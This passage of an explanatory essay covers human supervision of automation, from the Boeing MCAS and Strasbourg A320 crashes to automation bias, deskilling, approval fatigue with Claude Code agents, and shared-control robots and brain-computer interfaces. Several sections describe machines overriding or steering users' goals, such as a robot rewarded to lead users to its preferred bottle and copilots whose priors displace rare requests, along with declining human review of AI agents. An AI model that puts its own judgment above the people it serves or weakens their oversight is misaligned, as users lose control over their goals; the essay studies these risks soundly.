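By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the switches. The crew cut the power, but then could not move the stabiliser back by hand, probably because the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air held it in place. They restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again. They had information that the Lion Air crew had lacked, but they still lost the ability to act. The American and French agencies that took part in the investigation argued that the Ethiopian report should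 have included more about the crew's failure to control the speed.

At Strasbourg, the machine probably did what the pilots had set it to do, whereas on the MAX the software pushed the nose down without any command from the crew. Better displays might have saved the Strasbourg plane, but the MAX also needed limits on the software. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the reading is too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

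### How automation has made flying safer

A list of accidents makes automation look worse than it is, because nobody investigates the flights on which it prevented a crash. Airbus' *Flight Ops* credits protections in its newest generation of airliners with a 90% reduction in incidents where pilots lose control in flight, compared with the previous generation. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and newer planes differ from older ones in other ways.

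Flight envelope protections stop pilots from flying the plane outside safe limits, for example by pulling the nose up until the wings stall. They take away some of the pilot's control over details, but a pilot who pulls too hard almost never wants to stall, so losing a sub-goal protects a higher-level one. This works only if the software correctly identifies the danger, which MCAS failed to do.

Some automation helps the supervisor notice danger. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when a plane is about to fly into the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* reports that large American airliners crashed this way an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, when the system became compulsory. After 1978, there were no such crashes in most years.

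The Strasbourg plane had no such system. Air Inter had taken part in trials of an early version in the 1970s and decided against it because it gave so many false alarms. False alarms are a real problem, because people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Still, by the time of the crash, about 95% of the world's airliners that were supposed to carry the system had it, and Air Inter had begun buying it for its A320s.

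Designers can also make a machine's target easier to see. After the crash, Airbus changed the A320's window so that a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appears as "-3300", which pilots are unlikely to misread as 3.3 degrees. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) also proposed showing the selected descent on the main display, where pilots could compare it with the plane's actual descent.

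Experience with the aircraft helps too. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The Commission of Investigation (1993) cites research suggesting that pilots need about 800 hours on a new aircraft type before they know the limits of their own knowledge of it. International records showed accidents peaking at about 250 hours on a type, though the peak may partly reflect how many pilots have that much experience. The commission also notes that Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were both new to the A320 within three months of the crash.

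None of this has eliminated automation surprises. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still calls them a significant safety concern and describes two ways of explaining them. One compares what an individual pilot noticed with what they should have noticed, which points towards training and discipline. The other looks at how the pilots and the automation together make sense of what is happening, which points towards redesigning how people and machines share information. The Strasbourg commission recommended measures of both kinds.

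### Accepting what the machine says

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It is hard to measure from accidents because investigators rarely know what the same people would have done without the machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it directly in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students do a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half the students had a computer that alerted them to problems and recommended actions. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was usually right.

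When the computer failed to flag a problem, students using the computer responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. The task was evidently easy enough to do without the computer, so the aided students seem to have relied on its alerts to know when to look. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

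The students were not pilots and nobody could get hurt, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a cockpit. The first comparison also covers only the problems that the computer missed, so it shows how much worse people do when the aid fails, not whether the aid helps overall.

Experiments with language models have found something similar among professionals. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who got only correct advice.

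The doctors were free to reject the advice, had some training in how to check it, and were under no pressure from a machine that was already acting. They still did worse when the advice was wrong. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so the whole gap can't be attributed to bias, and some of it may come from how much the correct advice helped that group.

### Taking over a car

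Drivers supervising a partly automated car can nearly always overrule it, because the steering wheel and brake pedal work at all times, but doing so can take them several seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over from an automated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. There was no emergency, and the drivers could choose when to take over. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, typically about four and a half, or six if they had been reading. A car at that speed covers about 140 metres in four and a half seconds and about 800 metres in 26.

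These handovers were unhurried, and people can take over faster when they have to. But a driver who takes the wheel quickly may not yet understand the surrounding traffic, which can make the takeover unsafe.

Carmakers often try to keep drivers ready by reminding them to watch the road and hold the wheel. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether this is enough. On a test track, people supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the obstacle while looking at it.

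These drivers had a clear view and working controls, but they seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle and so didn't realise that they needed to act. Victor and colleagues had explicitly told some of them about the system's limits, but they still crashed. Most drivers did avoid the obstacle, so half an hour of good automation doesn't make everyone stop supervising. But measuring where people look and what they hold can't show whether they are supervising.

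### Losing the skill to judge

A driver who has used automation for half an hour still knows how to drive, but over months of use the skill may fade, as Bainbridge warned.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using such software for some examinations but not others. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

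Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If they did lose skill, it happened within months, despite their years of experience. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is also less able to notice when the software misses one, and may not know that their skill has declined.

The study doesn't prove that the software caused the decline. It wasn't randomised, and the clinics were much busier in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried or the patients different. In the same period, doctors using the software found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. This suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. The worry that AI weakens doctors' skill is plausible enough to justify a randomised trial, but it is too early to tell doctors that it does.

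### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Software agents now bring the same problems to ordinary office work. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and edit files on a user's computer. For a long time it asked permission before each such action unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

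Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. To find out what people miss, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a programming job and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

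Anthropic compared the testers with an automated classifier that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. According to the published counts, the testers caught only six commands that it missed, so adding a person would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison to justify a change in its default settings, which now leave most of the checking to the classifier. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, and real users might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from the older research on monitoring, and real users would probably show some decline too.

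Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. An AI model also graded the sessions. The result does not support the idea that asking a person every time is safer.

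People supervise more actively when they are asked about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans are less frequent and easier to compare with what the user wants. Users may also be rejecting a first draft rather than catching a mistake, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance. Still, the difference is the best sign in the data that people keep authority over goals while giving up control of the steps.

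Experienced users seem to have moved in this direction on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

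Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, not per action, so if experienced users set longer tasks, the agent may do more between interruptions even as the percentage rises.

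The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted into categories, 32% were to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% were to change the request, which are the clearest cases of someone changing a goal partway through. This could mean that users seldom change their minds within a task, or that they seldom think about the goal once the agent has started.

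Claude Code stops to ask the user a question more often than users interrupt it, and over twice as often in the hardest tasks as in the easiest. The most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches. This lets people decide when a decision is useful, which neither the A320 nor MCAS did. But it works only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. The settings the Strasbourg autopilot received were unambiguous, so nothing in them would have prompted a question.

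Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, which creates a strong temptation to review less.

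In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share. The increase shows how quickly the supervisor's job is growing. To show how well people supervise, Anthropic would have to publish how often they redirected work that Claude was leading, and how much of the work was already done by then.

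## Whether shared control carries out the person's intention or replaces it

In shared control, the person and the machine steer the same movement together, so the person may have no separate machine action to approve or refuse. A pilot who disagrees with an autopilot, by contrast, can switch it off and fly by hand. The machine in shared control has to infer what the person is trying to do while they are still doing it. A correct inference lets it carry out an intention that the person's command was too weak or clumsy to achieve, but if the inference is wrong, the person has to correct it through the same poor signal that made them need help.

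### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many apparently different kinds of assistance are versions of the weighted sum that the Pittsburgh arm later used:

*u* = (1 − *α*)*u*ₚ + *αu*ₘ

Here *u* is the command the robot carries out, *u*ₚ is the person's command, and *u*ₘ is the machine's prediction of what the person wants. This time the weight *α* applies to the machine's prediction, not the person's command.

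They proposed that *α* should rise with the machine's confidence in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose *D* is 40 cm and *α* equals the confidence. The person wants the object on the right, the machine has predicted the one on the left, and both command the same speed. When the hand is 30 cm from the left object, *α* is 0.25 and the arm moves right at half speed. At 20 cm the two commands cancel and the arm stops. At 10 cm the arm moves left at half speed, although the person is still telling it to go right.

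Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, except in contrived cases, the user can always find a command that gets a stuck arm moving again, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the arm will go where the user wants.

To test the rule, the researchers asked eight students to grasp the farther of two objects with a robot that copied their arm movements. They made the robot predict the right object in some trials and the wrong one in others. In its "timid" mode, the robot's share of control levelled off before it took full charge. In its "aggressive" mode, it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

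In a study where the average task took 28 seconds, a wrong prediction by the robot of what the person intended added about 30 seconds. Aggressive help was faster than timid help when the task was hard and the prediction was right, but slower when the prediction was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

When users saw the robot heading for the wrong object, they quickly moved against it. This lowered the robot's confidence in its prediction and gave them back control, so they could usually correct it. But these users were students with working arms, which a camera tracked. Someone steering with a noisy brain signal can't oppose the robot as clearly.

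The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concludes that the weight should also depend on the machine's confidence in the user and on who the user is. In Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project, users can adjust the weight themselves.

Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, shift control between person and robot for a different reason. Their robot learns to give the person more authority at decision points, such as when the robot could go either way round an obstacle or towards either of two objects. This fits the distinction between goals and sub-goals well, because the person has most say when the goal is in question and less when only the execution remains. The method helps only if the robot detects that there is a decision to make, which it will not do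 if it already predicts with high confidence that the person wants, say, the left object.

### Helping before the goal is known

Many shared-control systems first predict the person's goal and then help them reach it. They offer little or no help until the prediction is fairly certain, which may not happen until the movement is nearly over.

Javdani and colleagues (2018) developed an alternative that helps while the goal is still uncertain. Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, describes their method as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process with a part that the machine can't see. In this case the hidden part is the person's goal. The robot gives each possible goal a probability and updates the probabilities with every command. In a simplified form, it then chooses the action *a* with the lowest value of

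*P*(*g*₁)*C*(*a*, *g*₁) + *P*(*g*₂)*C*(*a*, *g*₂) + …

where *P*(*g*) is the probability of a goal and *C*(*a*, *g*) is the total cost of reaching it if the robot starts with that action. The cost could be the time taken or the distance travelled.

If a cup and a phone are both at the far end of a table, moving the arm forward brings it closer to both, so the robot can help before determining which one the person wants. It has to choose only later, when the cup is to the arm's left and the phone is to its right. If the robot then estimates a probability of 0.69 that the person wants the cup and 0.31 that they want the phone, each centimetre to the left shortens the expected distance to the wanted object by 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 cm, so the robot moves the arm left.

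This method has an advantage over blending with a single best guess because it keeps the less likely goals in the calculation. It doesn't commit to one goal until the goals require different movements. The more probable goal then determines the movement, unless the costs are very unequal.

### The cup and the phone

The probabilities depend on what the person usually wants and what their signal indicates now. Suppose a user reaches for the cup nine times out of ten and for the phone once. Before the user does anything, the robot gives the cup a probability of 0.9 and the phone 0.1. This time the user wants the phone, and produces a signal that is four times as likely from someone who wants the phone as from someone who wants the cup.

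Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by how well that goal explains the signal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*P*(phone | signal) = (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.4 / 1.3 ≈ 0.31

The signal has tripled the probability that the phone is the target, but the cup is still more than twice as likely, so the arm goes to the cup. The arm would go to the phone only if the signal favoured the phone by more than 9 to 1.

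The robot's reasoning is sound. If fetching the wrong object is equally bad either way, going to the cup is the best choice, even though it ignores what the user is asking for.

Suppose that on 100 occasions the user wants the cup 90 times and the phone 10 times. A signal with a 4 to 1 ratio points to the right object 80% of the time. A robot that follows the signal correctly brings the cup on 72 of the 90 occasions and the phone on 8 of the 10, for a total of 80 successes. A robot that uses the prior brings the cup every time, so it succeeds on 90 occasions but fails on all 10 when the user wants the phone.

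The score has risen from 80% to 90%, but the user no longer influences the outcome. If researchers replaced the brain signal with random noise of the same strength, the arm would still score 90%. In the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, swapping the brain signal changed the robot's target.

The loss occurs only when the user has an unusual goal. A user with predictable goals may never notice it, but one who often wants something different will find the machine hard to redirect. The unusual goals may also be the most important, for instance if the user wants the phone because they have fallen ill. A designer could count failing to reach the phone as worse than failing to reach the cup, but would have to know in advance which unusual goals are urgent.

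Repeating the signal can help. If a second signal is as strong as the first and its errors are independent, the combined evidence favours the phone by 16 to 1. The probability that the user wants the phone rises to 0.64, and the arm changes course. A robot that always waited for two signals would bring the phone 64% of the times the user wanted it, and would bring the right object about 93% of the time overall. With a weaker signal of only 1.5 to 1, the user would need six signals in a row, and the arm might reach the cup first. Errors caused by fatigue or a loose electrode are also likely to recur, so a second signal often adds less than this calculation assumes.

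A strong prior may come from the user's own habits, and people with very weak signals may get nothing done without one, so it isn't always an intrusion. The user in the example probably prefers a robot that always brings the cup to one that drops everything. But habits reflect past goals, and having authority over one's goals includes being able to change them.

Another solution is to ask the user to confirm the target. In the system that Zeng and colleagues built, the user looks at an object and then imagines a movement to confirm the choice. The screen draws a rectangle round the object to show which one the system has selected. The blended reaching begins only after this confirmation. This adds a step, but a user who wants the phone can choose it before the arm moves.

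### A copilot for a weak brain signal

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, provides some of the weakest signals used to control machines. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) covers 66 studies of devices that people control through EEG. Systems based on imagining the movement of different limbs mostly used four commands or fewer, possibly because decoders have difficulty distinguishing more. A choice among four commands carries at most two bits of information, so a machine that turns it into a smooth grasp must supply most of the detail.

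The copilot from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which let a paralysed man finish a task with a robotic arm, works with such signals. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports tests with four participants, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap of electrodes and performed or attempted movements, such as moving the left leg. A neural network recognised the signal pattern for each movement, and a Kalman filter turned the result into a steady velocity by combining each new estimate with the previous ones.

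The researchers checked whether the signal came from attempted movements rather than eye movements. People look where they want a cursor to go, and eye movements disturb EEG recordings, so a decoder could learn to follow the eyes. During training, the team therefore showed each instruction in one of eight places on the screen, chosen at random, so "left leg" might appear at the top right. Afterwards, the network's internal activity did not reliably predict which of the eight places the participant was looking towards.

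The first of two copilots helped participants steer a cursor to one of eight targets in a circle and hold it there for half a second, all within 24 seconds. The team trained it by reinforcement learning for 1.2 million steps, using a network that could draw on earlier movements as well as the current one. Science Media Centre Spain, in *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, reports that the paralysed participant's cursor control became almost four times better with this help. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, an earlier version of the study, reports a gain of up to 4.3 times in the speed of reaching targets.

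The second copilot used a camera above a table with four blocks and four crosses. The researchers gave an image-recognition model the words "small cube" and "cross", and the objects it found became the copilot's possible goals. The copilot did not learn what people might want to do with these objects. The participant steered the arm across the table, and the arm automatically picked up or put down a block when it came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or cross.

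In the simpler arm task, participants had to move one block to one cross. The three participants without paralysis succeeded in 25 of 80 trials unaided and 63 of 80 with the copilot. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 trials unaided and 10 of 32 with the copilot. The longer task was to move all four blocks in a set order, and he could finish it only with the copilot.

The copilot clearly added to what he could do. A person who can't move any block has almost no control over where the blocks go, whatever he intends. But he still failed in 22 of the 32 assisted trials, so a good copilot did not make up for a poor signal.

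The study's supplement describes delays that occurred when the copilot misidentified his goal. In four of his seven attempts at the longer task, the arm acted on a block or cross only if that goal also had the highest score on a formula using his position and direction of movement. Twice, he brought a block to a cross and the arm failed to put it down, which delayed him by about 18 and 11 seconds. Once, it picked up a block out of sequence, which delayed him by about 5 seconds. The researchers left these delays in the results.

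These errors did little harm because participants could undo them, for example by picking up a block they had put on the wrong cross and moving it. The same error would be more serious if the arm had poured a drink or pressed "send". This arm also began to grasp as soon as it was close enough to a block, whereas the Pittsburgh arm's hand closed only on the user's command. A user who only wanted to move the arm over a block might have picked it up.

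Choosing from a list of goals also excludes any goal not on it. A participant who wanted to put a block on a bare patch of table, or push it off the edge, seems to have had no way to tell this copilot. This limitation would not have affected the scores, because nobody asked participants to do either.

The UCLA tests could not reveal the problem with the cup and the phone either, because no goal was unusual. The eight targets came up equally often, and the team chose the blocks and their destinations at random. According to the press release in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, copilots are appealing because many everyday actions follow predictable patterns. A copilot in someone's kitchen could learn that they nearly always want the cup, and its average score would probably improve. Researchers would have to report its success on rare requests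 separately to find out whether it had become worse at them.

The researchers also tried the decoder for one day on two more people with paraplegia, whose signals did not change clearly enough when they tried to move their legs. The researchers didn't look for other movements that might have worked, and they stress that these two might still be able to control a BCI. But the study has no results for people like them, who would depend most on a copilot's guesses.

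Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, called it a preliminary proof of concept with a single patient and tasks unlike those of daily life. He also said the copilot reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user. As with the Pittsburgh arm, success rates alone can't show whether the user keeps control. The team could have tested this by telling participants to change targets halfway through a movement and measuring how often the machine followed.

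An earlier study in South Korea shows how little shared control can help when the brain signal carries almost no information about the user's intention. In *Vision-aided brain–machine interface training system for robotic arm control*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2019) blended EEG commands with a camera's estimate of the targets' positions. Their software chose the target closest to the decoded direction and updated the choice at every step so that the user could change their mind. In principle, this keeps the user in control. But when the brain signal had any weight, the two patients who tried the system touched the correct target less often than the 50% expected from guessing. If the researchers had given the camera all the weight, the arm would have reached a target smoothly every time, but the patients would have had no control over it.

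### When the machine rates another goal higher

The machines described so far are designed to infer what the person wants. Some designers think a machine should also assess what the person ought to want. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* (2026), an editorial, describes a broader shift in the field towards machines that "proactively assist users" instead of only receiving commands.

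Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, object that earlier work, including that of Javdani and colleagues, assumes users are always right about their goals. A user may choose a grasp that will slip, or stack a heavy object on a fragile one. In the paper's example, a user steers a robotic arm with a joystick towards the left-hand of two bottles. The robot rates the right-hand bottle as the better choice, perhaps because the other is too heavy for it or because the other's position is less certain.

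The robot uses the user's responses to estimate how adaptable they are, meaning how likely they are to switch to the robot's goal when they see the robot pursuing it. Adaptability ranges from 0, where the user never switches, to 1, where the user switches at once. The robot guides an adaptable user to the bottle on the right, but if the user insists on the one on the left, it follows their choice to keep their trust.

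The robot behaves this way because its reward function subtracts points for every step on which it appears to pursue a different goal from the user's. Suppose the right bottle is worth 20 points and the left one 10, both are ten steps away, and each step of disagreement subtracts 2 points. A user with an adaptability of 0.5 will disagree for about two steps on average, so the expected score for continuing towards the right bottle is 20 − 4 = 16 points, and the robot continues. A user who never adapts would disagree for all ten steps, leaving 20 − 20 = 0 points, so the robot goes to the left bottle for 10 points.

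If the designers reduce the penalty to half a point per step, the robot loses only 5 points by opposing the stubborn user. It then takes the right bottle for 15 points, however hard the user pulls the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues explain that the penalty is necessary because only the robot's actions move the arm, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the human completely. When two people carry a table, either can stop it from moving by pulling the other way. A joystick user can't physically stop the arm like this, and depends on the penalty the designers chose.

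Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people clearing a table with a robot. The human-robot teams performed significantly better with this method than when the robot strictly followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot remained high.

For most people clearing a table, the order of the bottles is a sub-goal. They lose nothing important if the robot changes it, and they gain if the robot avoids dropping a bottle. But the robot's scores don't account for why the user chose a particular bottle. If the left bottle holds medicine the user needs now, the robot is changing the goal that matters. The user can still get the medicine by insisting, if the penalty is large enough and they have the energy to continue.

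That last condition is a particular worry for people with paralysis. A robot that infers adaptability from how people respond may mistake fatigue, or a signal too weak to show an objection, for agreement. The users least able to resist could therefore appear the most willing to adapt, and the robot would lead them to its own choice.

### Decoders and brains that adapt to each other

People adapt to machines even when nobody has designed the machine to lead them. In a brain-computer interface, usually the user has to learn which imagined movements the decoder detects best, and the decoder has to adjust to the patterns that user produces.

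Kim and colleagues describe how such training can work in two phases. In the first, the arm moves to the targets automatically while the patient watches and imagines making the movement. Recordings from this phase are used to build a rough decoder. In the second, the patient steers the arm using that decoder and some help from the machine, and the new recordings are used to build a better decoder. The machine's help keeps the success rate high enough to motivate the patient, and the trainer can reduce this help as the patient improves.

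This works because the trainer knows the target. Since the arm was going to the left ball, the decoder can learn to associate the brain activity at that moment with "left". Used this way, the machine's assistance helps the user towards more control.

At home, nobody tells the decoder what the target is, so if it continues to learn, it may have to learn from its own guesses. In the example of the cup and the phone, the robot brought the cup all 100 times, including the 10 when the user wanted the phone. If the system treats each completed grasp as a record of what the user wanted, it now has 100 examples of the cup and none of the phone. Its prior for the cup rises above 0.9, and it learns to interpret the user's signals for the phone as requests for the cup. Signals that favor the phone over the cup by 9 to 1 will then no longer be enough to outweigh the prior.

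The user will probably adapt too. They might discover that an exaggerated effort gets the phone, which would give them a new signal and restore some of their authority. They might also stop asking for the phone, and the machine's record would then show a perfect match between what the user requests and what the arm does.

This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a finding, and it might not come true. Users may cancel unwanted grasps, and a careful designer would count each cancelled grasp as an error. A system could also learn only from occasions when the user has confirmed the goal.

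Dragan and Srinivasa provide some evidence for one part of the loop. They found that users moved less precisely when the help was aggressive, which made it harder for the software to predict their goal. Users had no reason to steer carefully when the robot was doing most of the work. Strong assistance can therefore weaken the evidence about what a person wants, which gives the machine's prior more influence over the next movement.

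### Words from a language model

Speech BCIs use the same calculation as the robot with the cup and the phone, but choose among sentences. As a person tries to speak, a decoder estimates which sounds they are attempting. A language model supplies the prior, which is the probability of each word sequence in ordinary English. The system then searches for the sentence that best fits both.

Francis Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, tested such a system with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. She communicated at 62 words a minute. The system got 23.8% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 9.1% wrong with a vocabulary of 50.

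The smaller vocabulary scored better but let her say far less. A language model has a similar but milder effect, because it keeps every word available but makes some less likely to be chosen. Suppose a user tries to say "Call Maude", and the decoded sounds favour "Maude" over "Mom" by 10 to 1. If the language model makes "Call Mom" 50 times as likely, "Maude" has a probability of 10/60, or about 17%, and the screen shows "Call Mom". The same bias makes errors more likely in names, jokes, poetry and unpopular opinions, and tests that use everyday sentences will mostly miss it.

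A stronger signal reduces the problem. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a system using 256 electrodes implanted in a man with ALS got 97.5% of words right with the large vocabulary. He used it in conversations for more than 248 hours. At that accuracy, the language model is mostly choosing between similar sounds. Speech also has an advantage over a moving arm, because the user can read a sentence before anyone else acts on it if the system waits for their approval.

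A chatbot that drafts replies has a larger role because it proposes what to say as well as how to say it. Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, was using the chatbot Grok to help him write. Smith has a Neuralink implant that lets him move a cursor and type. He described an app that listened to a conversation and offered him possible replies, which a copy of his former voice could read out. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose the app's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots and was pleased with how funny it was.

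He picked the reply and could have typed another, so nothing here suggests that the chatbot overruled him. The app also kept him in a conversation that would otherwise have moved on without him. If his goal was to take part and amuse his friend, he achieved it. But the idea of the carrots was not his, and the friend who heard it in his voice might reasonably have thought it was.

Disagreeing with the machine takes much longer for some people than for others. Someone who types eight words a minute with an implant needs two and a half minutes to write a 20-word reply, but only a few seconds to accept a suggested one. They may accept a reply that is only roughly what they meant, because the conversation would move on before they finished writing their own. A fast typist using the same chatbot can quickly replace a poor suggestion. Faster decoding would therefore give implant users more control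 over what they say, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

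## Whether people can tell when they have lost control

The Pittsburgh participants' lack of complaints about the assistance is good evidence of control only if people can feel when they lose it. That depends on whether the feeling of being in control comes directly from having control or from something that usually accompanies it, such as getting the expected result.

### Comparing what was expected with what happened

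The standard explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will see and feel. It then compares this prediction with the actual sensations. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the movement, and if they don't, the feeling weakens. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes the same mechanism as one explanation of why people can't tickle themselves. The brain has already predicted the touch and cancels part of the sensation.

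The model works best for movements of a person's own body. Wen and colleagues point out that it can't explain an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements after hearing instructions that described each movement in advance. The listeners had sent no commands to the other person's muscles, so their brains had no copy of a command to predict from. They knew what to expect from the instructions.

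Many researchers now think that the brain combines several cues to judge whether a person is in control. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) explain that these cues include signals from the motor system and information about the situation, and that the brain gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Someone who moves a cursor with a brain signal gets no sensation of movement from their muscles or skin, so what they see probably counts for more than usual.

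### Two ways to measure the feeling

The simplest method is to ask people whether, or how much, they felt in control, but their answers are easy to bias. Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several versions of a task tend to give each a different rating, even if they felt equally in control throughout.

The other common method, intentional binding, relies on a distortion in how people perceive time. In the original version, a person watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds, presses a key whenever they like, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. They then report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. People tend to report the press later and the tone earlier than they do in trials with only a key press or only a tone. If the reported press shifts 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the 250-millisecond interval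 feels like 190. The shortening disappears when something else causes the movement, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain. Many newer studies ask people to estimate the interval directly instead of using a clock.

Critics dispute whether the shortened interval measures agency at all. They argue that the interval feels shorter because people believe one event caused the other, whether or not they acted themselves. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that people also felt the interval shorten when a machine pressed the button. Wen and colleagues cite some studies in which the two measures agree and others in which they don't.

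Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had come to expect the tone so strongly that binding occurred even on trials when it never sounded. In another, people who shared a task with a computer showed no binding, even when they knew that they had caused the tone themselves. The length of a person's estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether they had control.

### A cursor that moves the right way

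In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) separated people's control over a cursor from the result they saw. Fifteen healthy people learned to move the cursor left or right by imagining clasping the hand on that side, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. An arrow showed them which way to move the cursor. After each trial, they answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control.

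In the first experiment, with eight of these people, the software delayed the cursor's response by up to 3.75 seconds and, on half the trials, also reversed the cursor's direction. When the cursor went the way the decoder indicated, "yes" answers fell from 84% with no added delay to 58% with the longest delay. When the software reversed the cursor, "yes" answers stayed between 20% and 34%, and the delay made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, with the other seven people, delays of up to a second had no detectable effect. With ordinary hand movements, people often feel less control after a delay of only 150 to 300 milliseconds.

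People usually said they were not in control of a reversed cursor, but they were responding more to where it went than to whether they had controlled it. The decoder read the intended direction correctly about 77% of the time, so a reversed cursor usually went the wrong way. When the decoder was wrong, the reversal sent the cursor the right way, and people tended to feel in control of it. In each version of the task that Evans and colleagues analysed, people were as likely to say they were in control as to say they were not when the cursor spent roughly two-thirds of its time moving in the direction of the arrow. After the researchers accounted for how much of the time the cursor moved in that direction, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in the answers.

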